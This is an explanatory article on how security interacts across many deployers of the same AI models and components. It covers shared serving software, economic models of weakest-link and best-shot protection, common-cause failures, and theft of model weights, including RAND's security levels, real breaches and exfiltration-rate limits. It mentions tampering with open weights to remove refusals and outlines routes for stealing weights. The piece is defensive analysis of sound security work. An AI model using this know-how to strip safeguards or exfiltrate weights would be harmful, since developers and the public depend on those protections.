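# Shared security of open-weight models and common components across many deployers

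## What do deployers share when they use the same model or component?

An AI language model is a set of files containing the model's weights. These are numbers, often billions of them, that training has adjusted and that determine how the model responds to any input. Training a large model is expensive and copying the files is cheap, so a fairly small number of organisations train models and a very large number run them, usually on much the same supporting software. Each deployer arranges its own protection. Shared security is about how much these separate arrangements depend on one another, that is, whether a careless deployer endangers the careful ones and whether a careful deployer protects anyone else.

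A model's developer is the organisation that trains it, and a deployer is anyone who runs it, in a product or for private use. A host is a deployer that runs the model on its own machines and sells or gives others access to it. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama or DeepSeek-R1, publishes the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. With a closed-weight model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only the developer and a few chosen hosts have the weights, and everyone else sends requests to a service.

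Open-weight is a weaker condition than open source. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied the download history of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. It calls a model open source only if its makers disclose its training data as well as its weights. In 2025, downloads of models without that disclosure overtook downloads of fully open source models for the first time.

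Many organisations use open-weight and closed-weight models side by side. Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed software developers. Of those adding AI features to an application, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and 50% used both, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026), a Japanese trade-press account of the results.

A component is a piece of software, a model file or a service that many systems build on. The components a system needs in order to run are its dependencies, and the dependencies of those components are the system's transitive dependencies. A component's supplier is upstream, and its users are downstream.

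A safeguard is a measure meant to stop harmful use of a model. Developers train some safeguards into the weights, such as by teaching the model to refuse to help with a weapon. Deployers place others around the model, such as a filter on its answers or a check on who may log in. Tampering means weakening or removing safeguards by changing the model's weights or internal workings. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can try this, but a customer of a closed-weight service can alter the model only as far as the provider allows.

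### One deployment, layer by layer

A hospital might want an assistant to draft replies to patients' messages and look things up in the hospital's guidelines. It might choose an open-weight model so that the messages never leave its machines.

The bottom layer of the system is the model's weights, and the hospital picks a model from the Qwen family. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 models that others had derived from Qwen by March 2026, and Constellation Research quoted a later Hugging Face report that gave 151,448. The hospital may not even download Alibaba's own files. Large models need a lot of expensive memory, so repackagers publish quantised versions, which store each number less precisely to fit the model on smaller machines. Longpre and colleagues found that three such groups (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. A hospital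 that takes its copy from one of them shares both the model and the repackager with many other users.

Deployers can also share a serving engine, the program that loads the model's weights onto processors and handles incoming requests. A common choice is vLLM, which is free and open source. @IT reported that the payments company Stripe runs open models on vLLM and handles 50 million calls a day. A hospital processing medical messages and a payments firm processing financial data can therefore run the same code, and a bug in how vLLM reads requests would be present in both systems.

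A gateway sits in front of the engine, checks who is making each request and routes it to the right model. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) gives the example of a model served through vLLM behind Envoy, a general-purpose network program also used by companies with no AI product. Organisations that call several models often add a library such as LiteLLM, which gives their applications one interface to all of them. Such a gateway tends to hold the keys to other services, and early in 2026 attackers published a malicious release of LiteLLM and used it to collect credentials.

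Deployers may also share the filters they use as safeguards. For example, a hospital that lets patients attach photographs may want to reject indecent ones automatically. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025), an analysis from the site's community pages, ranked a small image classifier for this job, made by the company Falcons.ai, seventh among all models on the site by downloads. A picture that gets past the classifier at one deployer will get past it at any other that runs the same version with the same settings, however different the rest of their security is.

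The hospital's own programmers write the application layer, but frameworks such as LangChain and LlamaIndex supply the code that strings model calls together. Searching the guidelines requires a second model, an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings end up close together. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* analysed a July 2026 snapshot in which the most popular embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 255.4 million downloads. Only the instructions given to the model, the documents, the user accounts and a modest amount of code belong to the hospital alone.

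In most cases, all of this runs on NVIDIA's processors, and according to Hugging Face, developers optimise most open models for them. The processors need drivers, and deployers often start from container images, which are ready-made bundles of system software that NVIDIA publishes. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that when NVIDIA patches an image, the change reaches both the training jobs and the serving systems built on it. A deployer therefore shares this layer with nearly everybody else, including the developers who trained the model.

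If the hospital had rented a closed-weight model instead, the provider would run the weights, the engine and the hardware, and the hospital would share a live service with the provider's other customers. The hospital would still need its own application, and probably its own gateway and filters.

### Misuse and compromise

When protection fails, the result can be misuse or compromise. In misuse, the person running the model uses it to harm third parties, for example by having it write fraudulent emails that trick people out of money. Compromise is an attack that harms the deployer or its users, as when someone breaks into a hospital's assistant and reads the patients' messages.

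Suppose the hospital puts its assistant behind a firewall, which blocks unwanted network traffic. The firewall makes it harder for a stranger to get at the patients' messages. But the stranger can also download the same model files from the public page where the hospital found them, modify them until the model stops refusing, and use it to write scam emails on a rented computer. None of this touches the hospital's network, so the firewall can't block it, and doubling the hospital's security budget wouldn't make the people who receive the emails any safer.

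The separation also protects the hospital from changes the stranger makes to their own copy. Those changes can harm the hospital only if the stranger publishes the altered files and the hospital later downloads them by mistake. That exception matters because the hospital could also download malicious code in an update to a component it trusts, and a firewall offers little protection in either case.

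Some attacks combine the two harms. An intruder might compromise the hospital's server and then misuse its model to send the scam emails. Blocking the intruder with the firewall helps the public slightly, because it denies the intruder a free machine, but the weights are public, so the intruder can rent another machine and run the same model there.

### Five things to have in common

Two deployers that "share a model" may share any of five things. They share a secret when each hosts a closed-weight model and so holds a copy of weights that outsiders must not obtain. They share a capability when each can get the same work, including harmful work, out of the same model. They share a flaw when every copy of the code or weights they run has the same defect. They share a source of supply when they depend on one party for files, updates or a running service. For example, Anthropic's customers lost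 access to Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, when a US export order aimed at foreign users led to the model going offline for everyone. Finally, they share a repair when they can all install somebody's fix to a common component.

A deployment usually involves several of these kinds of sharing. The hospital shares a capability with everyone who has downloaded its model, flaws with the other users of vLLM, and a supplier with everyone who gets images from NVIDIA, but the weights are not a secret it shares with any of them. How much the least-protected member affects the rest of the group depends on what they share. A host with weak security can leak a secret that all the others are protecting, so the secret is only as safe as that host. A deployer that doesn't apply an available fix mainly endangers itself and its own users.

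### How much is shared

Cesarano and Monperrus, of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, tried to measure the software that deployers share. They listed the jobs that an AI system needs done, from preparing data to serving answers, and had a language model propose open-source projects for each job. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as a company's engineering blog, documented its use in production, which left a reference stack of 48 projects. They then used the standard package managers of six software ecosystems to find each project's direct and indirect dependencies.

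The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, about 97 each, and resolve to 11,508 packages in total. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the packages beneath them another 309 million, for a total of roughly 392 million. Operators therefore take on nearly four lines of code they didn't deliberately choose for every line in the projects they did. About 51 million of the 82.6 million lines belong to general infrastructure (containers, build systems, monitoring) that the data, training and serving layers all rely on, so a fault there can reach every layer at once.

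No single deployer runs all 48 projects, and the hospital, which trains nothing, could do without many of them. But the count leaves out the operating system, the processor drivers, and the indirect dependencies of components written in C and C++. It also doesn't measure how many organisations use each part. For models, the best available proxy for that is downloads.

Most Hugging Face downloads go to a small share of its models and publishers. In October 2025 the site held about 2.1 million models, and *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* attributes 80.22% of all downloads to 50 publishers, including companies, universities and individuals. The 1,000 most downloaded models accounted for 77.89%. theCUBE Research reported that downloads were still concentrated in August 2026, when 1.5% of the site's 2.96 million model repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads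 and 85.6% of repositories had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads.

Raw counts overstate real use, however, because machines do much of the downloading. The developers of vLLM, for example, have an automated test that fetches an old model called OPT-125M again and again, though hardly anyone uses it. Longpre and colleagues had access to Hugging Face's internal logs and counted at most one download of a model per user per day. This brought the total for June 2020 to August 2025 down to 2.2 billion, against the 45.4 billion on the public counters a few weeks later. On the cleaner count, 2,875 models out of 1.88 million took 49.6% of downloads, which is less extreme than the public counters suggest and still very steep. (Hugging Face gives the same 49.6% as the share of the top 200 models. That looks like a slip: the 2,875 are the models that made the top 200 in at least one of 265 weeks.)

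Even an accurate count of downloads would only roughly indicate the number of deployers. A firm may download a model once and copy it to a thousand servers, and Stripe could handle its 50 million daily calls with a handful of downloads.

Among the 50 leading publishers, 92.48% of downloads went to models with fewer than a billion parameters (individual weights), which is tiny by current standards. Text encoders, which are used for search and classification, accounted for more than 45%, and the type of model behind chatbots accounted for 9.5%. Automated tests inflate the numbers for small models in particular, as Hugging Face notes, but the preference for small models is real. The most widely shared models are thus mostly components inside other systems, like the hospital's image filter and its search model. The main worry for those models is compromise, because one bad file or undiscovered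 flaw would reach a very large number of deployers. Popularity matters much less for misuse. A determined wrongdoer needs only one copy, so a capable open-weight model with a few thousand downloads is as available to them as one with a hundred million.

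## How do many deployers' protections combine?

One careless deployer may endanger all the others, leave them unaffected, or even draw attackers away from them, depending on how their separate efforts combine. Economists first studied this for public goods, such as flood defences that protect everyone in an area whether or not they helped to pay. Jack Hirshleifer compared the main possibilities in 1983. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied them to computer systems and illustrated them with the defence of a city.

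In the total effort case, the city has one wall, and its strength depends on the work of all the builders added together. In the weakest-link case, the wall's height varies and attackers climb over at the lowest point. In the best-shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest one matters. If x₁ and x₂ are the efforts of two builders, the protection F that the city gets is:

- total effort: F = x₁ + x₂
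- weakest link: F = min(x₁, x₂)
- best shot: F = max(x₁, x₂)

With more builders, F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum over all of them.

### Who does the work

Varian assumes that each party i receives a value vᵢ if the system holds and pays cᵢ for each unit of its effort xᵢ. The system holds with probability P(F), which rises with F, but more and more slowly. The party's expected payoff is P(F)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ. A party protecting a system alone would add effort until one more unit cost as much as the extra safety was worth, which happens where vᵢP′(x) = cᵢ. It would exert more effort if it had more to lose or a lower cost per unit. Varian then looks for Nash equilibria, where no party can gain by changing only its own effort.

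As an invented example, let P(F) = 1 − e^(−F), and let a unit of effort cost 1. A hospital values a working system at 10, and a small shop values it at 2. Alone, the hospital would buy ln 10 ≈ 2.30 units of effort, giving its system a 90% chance of holding. The shop alone would buy ln 2 ≈ 0.69 units, giving its system a 50% chance.

If the two share a system under total effort, the hospital buys its 2.30 units and the shop buys nothing, because it already has more protection than it would have bought on its own. Varian proves that, in general, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost makes all the effort and the others free-ride. He gives the same result for best shot, except that when the two parties are nearly alike, there is another equilibrium in which the one with slightly less at stake makes all the effort and the other free-rides.

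Under the weakest-link rule, a party adds no protection by putting in more effort than the other. Each party therefore matches the other, but only up to its own stopping point. The shop stops at 0.69 units, so the hospital stops there too, and both have a system that holds with probability 50%. The party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for everyone, so the hospital can't make the system more secure by spending more on its own protection.

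The weakest-link result is also much further from the joint optimum, the outcome that is best for the hospital and the shop together. Under total effort, the joint optimum gives a 92% chance of holding, and the hospital's effort alone gives 90%. Under the weakest-link rule, the joint optimum is 1.79 units of effort each, which gives an 83% chance, compared with at most 50% in equilibrium. Moving to that optimum would leave the shop about 0.4 worse off and the hospital about 2.2 better off, so the hospital would benefit from paying for some of the shop's security.

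In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a note correcting a diagram in his earlier paper, Hirshleifer (1985) found the same kind of gap. The efficient level lies between the most one party would contribute and the most the other would, and within that range one party can gain only at the other's expense.

Under the weakest-link rule, protection falls short of the joint optimum because the parties differ. Varian shows that if everyone has the same costs and values, the best weakest-link equilibrium is also the joint optimum, however large the group. If their costs differ, the equilibrium depends on the highest cost in the group, while the joint optimum depends on the average. Adding members therefore makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds protection very expensive, but it makes a total-effort system more reliable, because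 the group is also more likely to include someone who finds it cheap. The deployers of a popular open-weight model range from hospitals with security teams to hobbyists, so wherever the weakest-link rule applies to them, protection should fall well short of the joint optimum.

Many groups fall between the rules. Hirshleifer's formula for such cases ranks the contributions from smallest to largest, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. If every weight is 1, the formula gives the total-effort rule. If the smallest contribution has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, it gives the weakest-link rule. If the weights fall gradually from the smallest contribution to the largest, the careless members matter most but the others still count.

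### Why a weakest-link group can settle at any level

In the example, 0.69 units each is the highest of many equilibria. If both parties are at 0.3 units, neither gains by raising its effort alone, because the other's 0.3 still determines the group's security. Neither gains by cutting its effort, because the safety it would lose is worth more than the money it would save. The same is true of every common level from zero to 0.69, so the theory by itself doesn't predict how secure the group will be.

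Varian and Hirshleifer both expect the group to reach the highest of these levels, since everyone prefers it to the others. Varian adds that if one party moves first and the other sees its choice, the highest level is the only equilibrium. The first mover can safely commit to it, knowing the other will follow.

Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, are less hopeful. In their model each member can spend on protection, which makes a successful attack less likely, and on self-insurance, which makes it less costly. A firewall is protection and a backup is self-insurance. A member's expected payoff is

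U = M − pL(1 − s)(1 − H) − be − cs

where M is the member's starting wealth, p the chance of an attack and L the loss if one succeeds. The member chooses a level of protection e and a level of self-insurance s, each between 0 and 1, and b and c are the prices of full protection and full self-insurance. H is the protection of the group, which is the average of everyone's e under total effort, the lowest e under the weakest-link rule and the highest e under best shot.

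In this model, a weakest-link group can maintain protection if protection is worth its price, everyone starts out secure enough, and each member believes that nobody will drop out. If every member has a small chance ε of giving up protection altogether, the chance that at least one of N members does so is 1 − (1 − ε)^N. With ε at 1%, this is about 39% for 50 members and over 99% for 500. Members who expect a defection will stop paying for protection and rely on their own backups, which don't help anyone else. Grossklags and colleagues also show that full protection is impossible if even one member finds self-insurance cheaper than protection.

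Much of this disagreement depends on what the members know about one another. A developer that licenses its weights to four hosts can inspect those hosts, and each host can find out what the others have promised, so the highest equilibrium is a reasonable guess. The thousands of organisations that run vLLM mostly don't know who the other users are. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, analysed a weakest-link group whose members know only their own costs. They found that several equilibria remain even if the members start out alike, and that the best is still inefficient.

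The two models also appear to conflict on total effort. As a group of identical parties grows, their combined effort stays the same in Varian's model but tends to disappear in the model of Grossklags and colleagues. In the latter, a member of a group of 50 will pay for protection only if its expected loss pL is more than 50 times the price b, and even then only if self-insurance is expensive enough. The models differ because Grossklags and colleagues divide the sum of efforts by the number of members, so each unit of effort adds less protection in a larger group. Varian's version fits bug fixes in vLLM, because a fix is worth as much to each user however many there are. The averaged version fits shared traffic or storage, where one well-run machine among 50 improves the whole by a fiftieth.

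In the best-shot game, one well-protected member is enough to protect the group. Grossklags and colleagues find that identical members who all act at the same time never reach a stable outcome, because each has a reason to start protecting when nobody does and to stop and rely on the others once some do. A stable outcome is easier to reach if one member has far more to lose than the rest and takes on the protection. A planner acting for the whole group would normally appoint one member to protect fully and tell the others to spend nothing.

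### Attackers who choose their target

In the weakest-link game, a breach of the weakest member harms everyone. Grossklags and colleagues add a game they call weakest target, in which the attacker breaks into the least-protected member and leaves the rest alone. Member i's protection H is 0 if its effort eᵢ is the lowest in the group and 1 otherwise. Their example is a criminal who wants a machine to send spam from and doesn't care whose it is. An intruder looking for free processors to run a language model on would behave much the same way.

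This game has no equilibrium in which each member picks a fixed level of protection. The least-protected member can avoid attack by spending slightly more than the next-lowest member, who then has the same reason to spend more. Protection rises until everybody is at the maximum, where all are tied for lowest and the attacker hits them all. Their spending then protects no one, so they drop back to zero and the cycle repeats.

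The members can still reach an equilibrium by choosing their levels at random. In that equilibrium, each relies on self-insurance alone with probability 1 − (c/pL)^(1/(N−1)). If self-insurance costs half the expected loss, this probability is 50% in a group of two and 1.4% in a group of 50, so almost everyone in a large group gambles that somebody else will be easier to attack.

A careless member is useful to its neighbours because it draws the attack away from them. A planner would deliberately leave one member with no protection and give all the others only slightly more than none. Grossklags and colleagues suggest that the sacrificed member could be a honeypot, a decoy computer set up to attract intruders. In a second version of the game, protection can defeat the attack on the weakest member. Everyone then protects fully if protection costs each member no more than self-insurance. If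 it costs even one member more, the arrangement breaks down.

Being slightly better protected than a neighbour helps only if the attacker stops after the easiest target. An attacker with an automated tool can try every server on the internet and break into all those that lack a particular fix. Poorly protected deployers then don't divert attacks from the others, so each deployer's safety depends on its own protection.

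Other models let the attacker decide how much to spend as well as where. In a Colonel Blotto game, two players divide limited budgets among several contests, and the higher spender wins each one. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, a survey of such games, include a case in which the defender must hold all of n targets and the attacker needs only one. If the defender's budget is X and the attacker's is Y, and each must keep to its budget only on average, the defender's chance of holding everything is

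- X/(2nY) if X is less than nY
- 1 − nY/(2X) if X is at least nY

In a model with one attacker and one defender who have equal budgets, the defender keeps a single target safe half the time and all 50 targets safe 1% of the time. To raise the probability to 90%, the defender needs five times the attacker's budget for one target and 250 times the attacker's budget for 50. The defender does best to protect all the targets equally, at a level drawn at random, while the attacker puts everything into one randomly chosen target. Separate deployers would probably do worse than these figures, because the defender in the model controls the whole budget and can coordinate the protection of every target.

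Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, reach a similar result for players who choose how much force to use and pay for it. If losing one target brings down the network, the attacker strikes one target at random. If the network survives as long as one target does, an attacker who strikes at all has to strike every target.

Kovenock and Roberson also report an experiment they ran with Sheremeta in 2010, using a network in which losing any target meant losing everything. When the higher spender won each target for certain, attackers struck a single random target more than 80% of the time. When higher spending only improved the odds, theory predicted that attackers would strike every target, but they did so less than 30% of the time and struck a single one almost 45% of the time. Attackers thus seem to prefer a single target somewhat more than the theory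 would justify.

Böhme and Moore's model of the iterated weakest link follows one defender over several rounds. In each round the attacker targets the weakest point, which the defender can identify only roughly in advance. The defender may therefore do better to hold back some spending and fix the weaknesses that attacks reveal, since protection bought in advance may go to places that nobody would have attacked. This approach is sensible if the defender can survive the first breach, but it doesn't help protect a secret, which is lost in the first round.

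### Fifty deployers

The combined risk depends heavily on who is harmed, as a small calculation shows. Suppose 50 organisations hold copies of the same model. In any year, 49 of them each have a 1% chance of a breach and the other has a 30% chance, and the breaches are independent.

Suppose first that any breach harms all of them, as it would if the model's weights were a secret. The secret survives the year only if all 50 hold, so the chance of losing it is

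1 − 0.99^49 × 0.70 ≈ 57%

Bringing the careless organisation up to the standard of the others reduces the total risk from 57% to 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. This is by far the best single improvement, since making one of the careful organisations perfectly secure instead would lower the risk by less than half a percentage point. The remaining risk is still large because there are so many holders. If only five organisations held the secret, including the careless one, the risk would be about 33%, which is lower than with 50 careful holders. To keep the total risk down to 1% with 50 holders, each would need a yearly risk of about 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

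This differs from the weakest-link formula, which counts only the least-protected holder and would put the risk at 30%. That formula is correct if anyone able to breach a careful organisation would also have breached the careless one, so the careful ones add no risk. If no two breaches fell in the same year, the risks would add up to 79%. If breaches are independent, the risk is between these two figures. The group's risk is therefore at least as high as that of its least-protected holder, and the other holders can make it much higher.

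A holder also gains less from its own precautions, and so has less incentive to take them, the more likely it is that someone else will lose the secret anyway. Kunreuther and Heal studied this effect under the name "interdependent security".

Now suppose that each breach harms only the organisation that suffers it, as when an intruder reads one hospital's messages. The expected number of breaches in a year is 49 × 0.01 + 0.30 = 0.79. If the careless organisation reduces its risk to 1%, the expected number falls to 0.5, but only that organisation and its users benefit. The risk to each of the other 49 stays at 1%.

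### Failures with a common cause

So far we have treated breaches as independent. But deployers that run the same software may share a flaw, so an attacker who finds it can get into all of them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Nuclear engineers did much of the early work on it, because a power station relies on spare pumps and generators, and a spare is of little use if whatever stops the main machine also stops the spare. Rausand and Lundteigen's teaching slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline on modelling such failures to a US reactor safety study of 1975.

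Suppose 50 deployers each have a 1% chance of a breach in a year, and each breach harms only its victim. The expected number of breaches is 0.5, whether the failures are independent or all come from one shared flaw. If they are independent, the chance of ten or more breaches in a year is about 7 in 100 billion. If they all come from one shared flaw, either all 50 deployers are breached or none are, so the chance of ten or more is 1%.

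The beta-factor model covers the cases in between. It attributes a fraction β of each unit's total chance of failure, q, to a common cause that makes every unit fail together. The remaining (1 − β)q is the unit's chance of failing on its own. Suppose two pumps each have a 1% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.01%. If β is 10%, the chance of a common failure is 0.1%, and the total chance that both fail is about 0.11%, which is about eleven times as high.

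For the 50 deployers, the model gives the following:

| Share of risk with a common cause (β) | Expected breaches | Chance of at least one | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 39% | 7 in 100 billion |
| 10% | 0.5 | 36% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 0.5 | 1% | 1% |

Even a small common share dominates the risk of a mass failure. With β at 1%, the chance of ten or more breaches would be 1 in 10,000, more than a million times the independent figure. An insurer or government that has to deal with many victims at once should therefore care a great deal about what deployers have in common, even though the average deployer's risk is the same in every row.

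The chance of at least one breach moves the other way, from 39% down to 1%. For 50 holders of one secret, where a single breach is as bad as fifty, failing together would be better than failing separately, because an attacker would get one chance against a shared security system instead of fifty chances against different ones. Diverse systems help prevent every holder from being breached at once, but they are poor protection for a secret that many people hold.

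The beta-factor model is crude. It assumes that every unit in the group fails when the common cause occurs, according to *Beta Factor Model*, a help page from the software company PTC. But deployers of the same program will use different versions and settings, so an attack that works on one may fail on another. Researchers have measured the extent of this for language models. Finer models give separate probabilities to two failures, three failures and so on. β is also hard to estimate from past breaches because attackers, unlike the causes of pump failures, can deliberately target shared weaknesses. A criminal who can choose between a flaw in one company's website and a flaw in vLLM has good reason to work on vLLM.

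### One finder is enough

When deployers share software, one deployer's discovery can also help the others. Suppose 50 deployers run the same program, which contains a dangerous flaw, and each has an independent 5% chance of finding it during a year. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. This is a best-shot situation because one success is enough to protect everyone, provided the finder reports the flaw and the others install the repair.

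Free-riding is a problem. When each of 50 deployers has a 5% chance of finding a flaw and 49 are already searching, the fiftieth adds only about 0.4 percentage points to the chance that at least one of them finds it, so it may well decide to save its money. If half the group reasons this way, the chance of finding the flaw falls to 72%, and with ten searchers it is 40%. These figures also depend on the searches being independent. If all 50 deployers run the same scanning tool, which either recognises the flaw or misses it, their combined chance is still 5%.

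The same arithmetic applies to attackers. If fifty criminals each have a 5% chance of finding the flaw, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them will find it, and they have no reason to report it.

### Layers within a deployment

In *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, Hoepman rejects the saying that a system is only as secure as its weakest link. He argues that engineers don't build good systems as chains. An aircraft, for example, can land safely after losing an engine. A burglar who breaks the weakest lock still has to deal with the alarm, and an intruder who gets through a company's firewall still has to avoid its network monitoring and the antivirus software on each computer. He suggests thinking of security as a wall that people shoot at. A broken measure leaves a hole in the wall, but the attacker usually has to make several holes before one is big enough to crawl through.

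He is right about a single deployment, and the gain from layering can be large. If a hospital protects its assistant with three measures that each stop nine intruders out of ten, and the measures fail independently, only one intruder in 1,000 gets past all three. The gain shrinks if the measures share a weakness, such as one administrator's password that switches off all three. Apart from such shared weaknesses, layers turn a single deployment into something close to a best-shot system, in which one working measure is enough to stop an attack.

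An intruder has to pass the hospital's firewall and then its monitoring, but someone who wants a secret held by 50 organisations only has to breach one of them. Separate deployers therefore don't provide layers for each other. Suppose the 49 careful organisations in the earlier example add layers that cut their yearly risk from 1% to 0.1% each, while the careless one stays at 30%. The chance of losing the secret falls from 57% to about 33%, and no further spending by the 49 could bring it below 30%. If the careless one adds the same layers and its risk also falls tenfold, to 3%, the chance drops to about 8%. Layers are therefore well worth having for holders of a common secret, but only if every holder has them.

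Hoepman also counts measures that limit the damage after a breach. His example is a smart card that stores money. If someone forges or tampers with a card, the operator can spot the odd transactions and blacklist the card's number so that shops refuse it. This works because the thief has to keep using machines that the operator controls. But a thief who has copied a model's weights can run them on any suitable computer without contacting the developer or the other hosts again.

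## What if secret weights are held by many hosts?

The weights of a closed-weight model are the clearest case of a shared secret. The developer may run copies in several cloud companies' data centres and let a few large customers run the model on their own machines. Every copy contains the whole model, so a thief needs to steal only one.

Thieves want the weights because training a model is expensive and running it is cheap. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research institute RAND, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief also has to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but may be able to work that out from the weights.

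### Using a model and holding a copy

Most customers of a closed-weight model reach it through a service, usually with a key that identifies their account. Someone who steals a key can use the model until the provider cancels the key, and the provider can monitor their use until then.

In 2025, an employee of Elon Musk's xAI left such a key in a public code repository. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025), the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially adapted models and still worked almost two months after a security firm had warned the employee. Anyone who found the key could have sent prompts to those models, but the weights stayed on xAI's servers and the company could end the access at any time.

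Something similar happened to Anthropic in April 2026. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a handful of people in a private chat group gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had called too dangerous to release. One of them was an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's habits. They reportedly used the model, which is serious, but that didn't give them a copy of it.

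Criminals also steal access to resell it. In *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, Greig (2026) cites Google investigators who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and up to $1 million in total at some organisations. The victim can stop these losses by revoking the access, but a thief who has copied the weights can keep using them without an account.

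### How thieves could get the weights

RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories, by interviewing 32 experts and searching for past attacks. The methods include exploiting flaws in outdated software, stealing passwords, bribing employees, hiding devices and, in the most extreme case, military takeover. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real targets of some kind.

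Additional, less secure copies and outside suppliers with access to sensitive information are two of the routes that matter especially for shared weights. RAND points out that a thief can take the weights from a less secure copy even if the system's security is otherwise comprehensive. Spending more on one kind of protection doesn't compensate for gaps in another, so the weakest-link argument applies to the routes into each host as well as to the hosts themselves.

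RAND then defined five security levels (SLs) according to which attackers a system could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of all copies |
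| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use weights without easily copying them |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Encryption in use, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every kind of attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

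They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, which would be hard for a developer with many hosts. Ten hosts with three administrators each would make 30 people, before counting the developer's own staff.

If a developer at SL4 gives a copy of its weights to a host at SL2, the weights have only SL2 protection against anyone who knows the host has them. Outsiders can therefore learn little about the weights' security from the developer's level unless they also know the levels of its hosts.

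### What is known about developers and hosts

There is little public evidence about which security levels developers reach. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to the know-how behind AI systems, which is harder to guard than weights because it is spread across documents, code and people's heads. The paper says that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures required at the lower levels. This statement doesn't cover the companies that hold weights on a developer's behalf.

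A break-in at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, gives some idea of the risk. On 6 October 2026, the company discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. At first it found no sign that the intruder had reached customers' models or datasets, according to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). In November, it confirmed that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). A developer that relies on a host to report a theft may therefore wait weeks for an accurate answer.

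The second breach began on 23 October, when attackers attacked a cloud provider that ran Fireworks' development machines. A day later, they used the provider to reach those machines. Fireworks' customers were therefore also relying on the security of a supplier they had probably never assessed. A developer counting the holders of its weights has to include its hosts' suppliers.

Fireworks didn't report the theft of a complete model, and many of the models it runs aren't secret. The software company Notion, for example, used Fireworks to serve open-weight models. A breach could have exposed Notion's customer data, but the models' weights were already legally available to download.

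Attackers can also reach a model through another customer's account on the same host. In 2024, researchers from the security firm Wiz uploaded malicious models to three platforms (Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core) and broke out of the software partitions meant to separate customers. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) reported that they reached other customers' private models and data. All three companies fixed the flaws, but the research showed that a model could be exposed even if its owner and the host's staff handled their passwords correctly.

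### Protecting weights on someone else's machines

A developer can encrypt weights on a disk or while sending them to a host. But the processor normally has to decrypt them before it can run the model, and then the host's administrators, or an intruder with the same access, can copy them from the machine's memory.

Confidential computing, or encryption in use, keeps the weights encrypted in memory. The processor decrypts them only inside a protected area that the machine's administrators can't read. The developer confirms that the host is using such a processor through hardware attestation, in which the processor signs a report identifying the hardware and the software it has loaded. The developer's system checks the report and sends the decryption key only if both are on its approved list. The host can then run the model without being able to read the weights.

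In the earlier example of 50 holders with a 1% yearly risk each, encryption in use would cut the chance of losing the secret from 39% to about 5% if it stopped nine out of ten break-ins. But the protection fails if the approved software leaks the weights, or if someone finds a way to read the protected area. If all 50 hosts use the same type of processor and attackers learn of a flaw in it, the risk returns to 39% until someone fixes the flaw.

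RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step, but in mid-2024 RAND still described it as at an early stage and not ready for production.

Another approach is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The largest models fill terabytes, while the text they produce takes up very little space. A connection that carries 125 megabytes a second could send out one terabyte of weights in a little over two hours. But a host that produces 25,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, needs to send only 100 kilobytes a second. If the hardware enforced that limit, stealing the weights would take 116 days and stop all normal service during that time. A thief who wanted to avoid notice would need even longer.

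The limit is weaker in practice than this suggests. A quantised copy might be a quarter of the size and take only 29 days. A busier host needs a higher limit. A thief who had broken into ten hosts could take a different tenth of the weights from each, so the number of hosts matters here too. RAND reports a heated debate among its experts about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful, and others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

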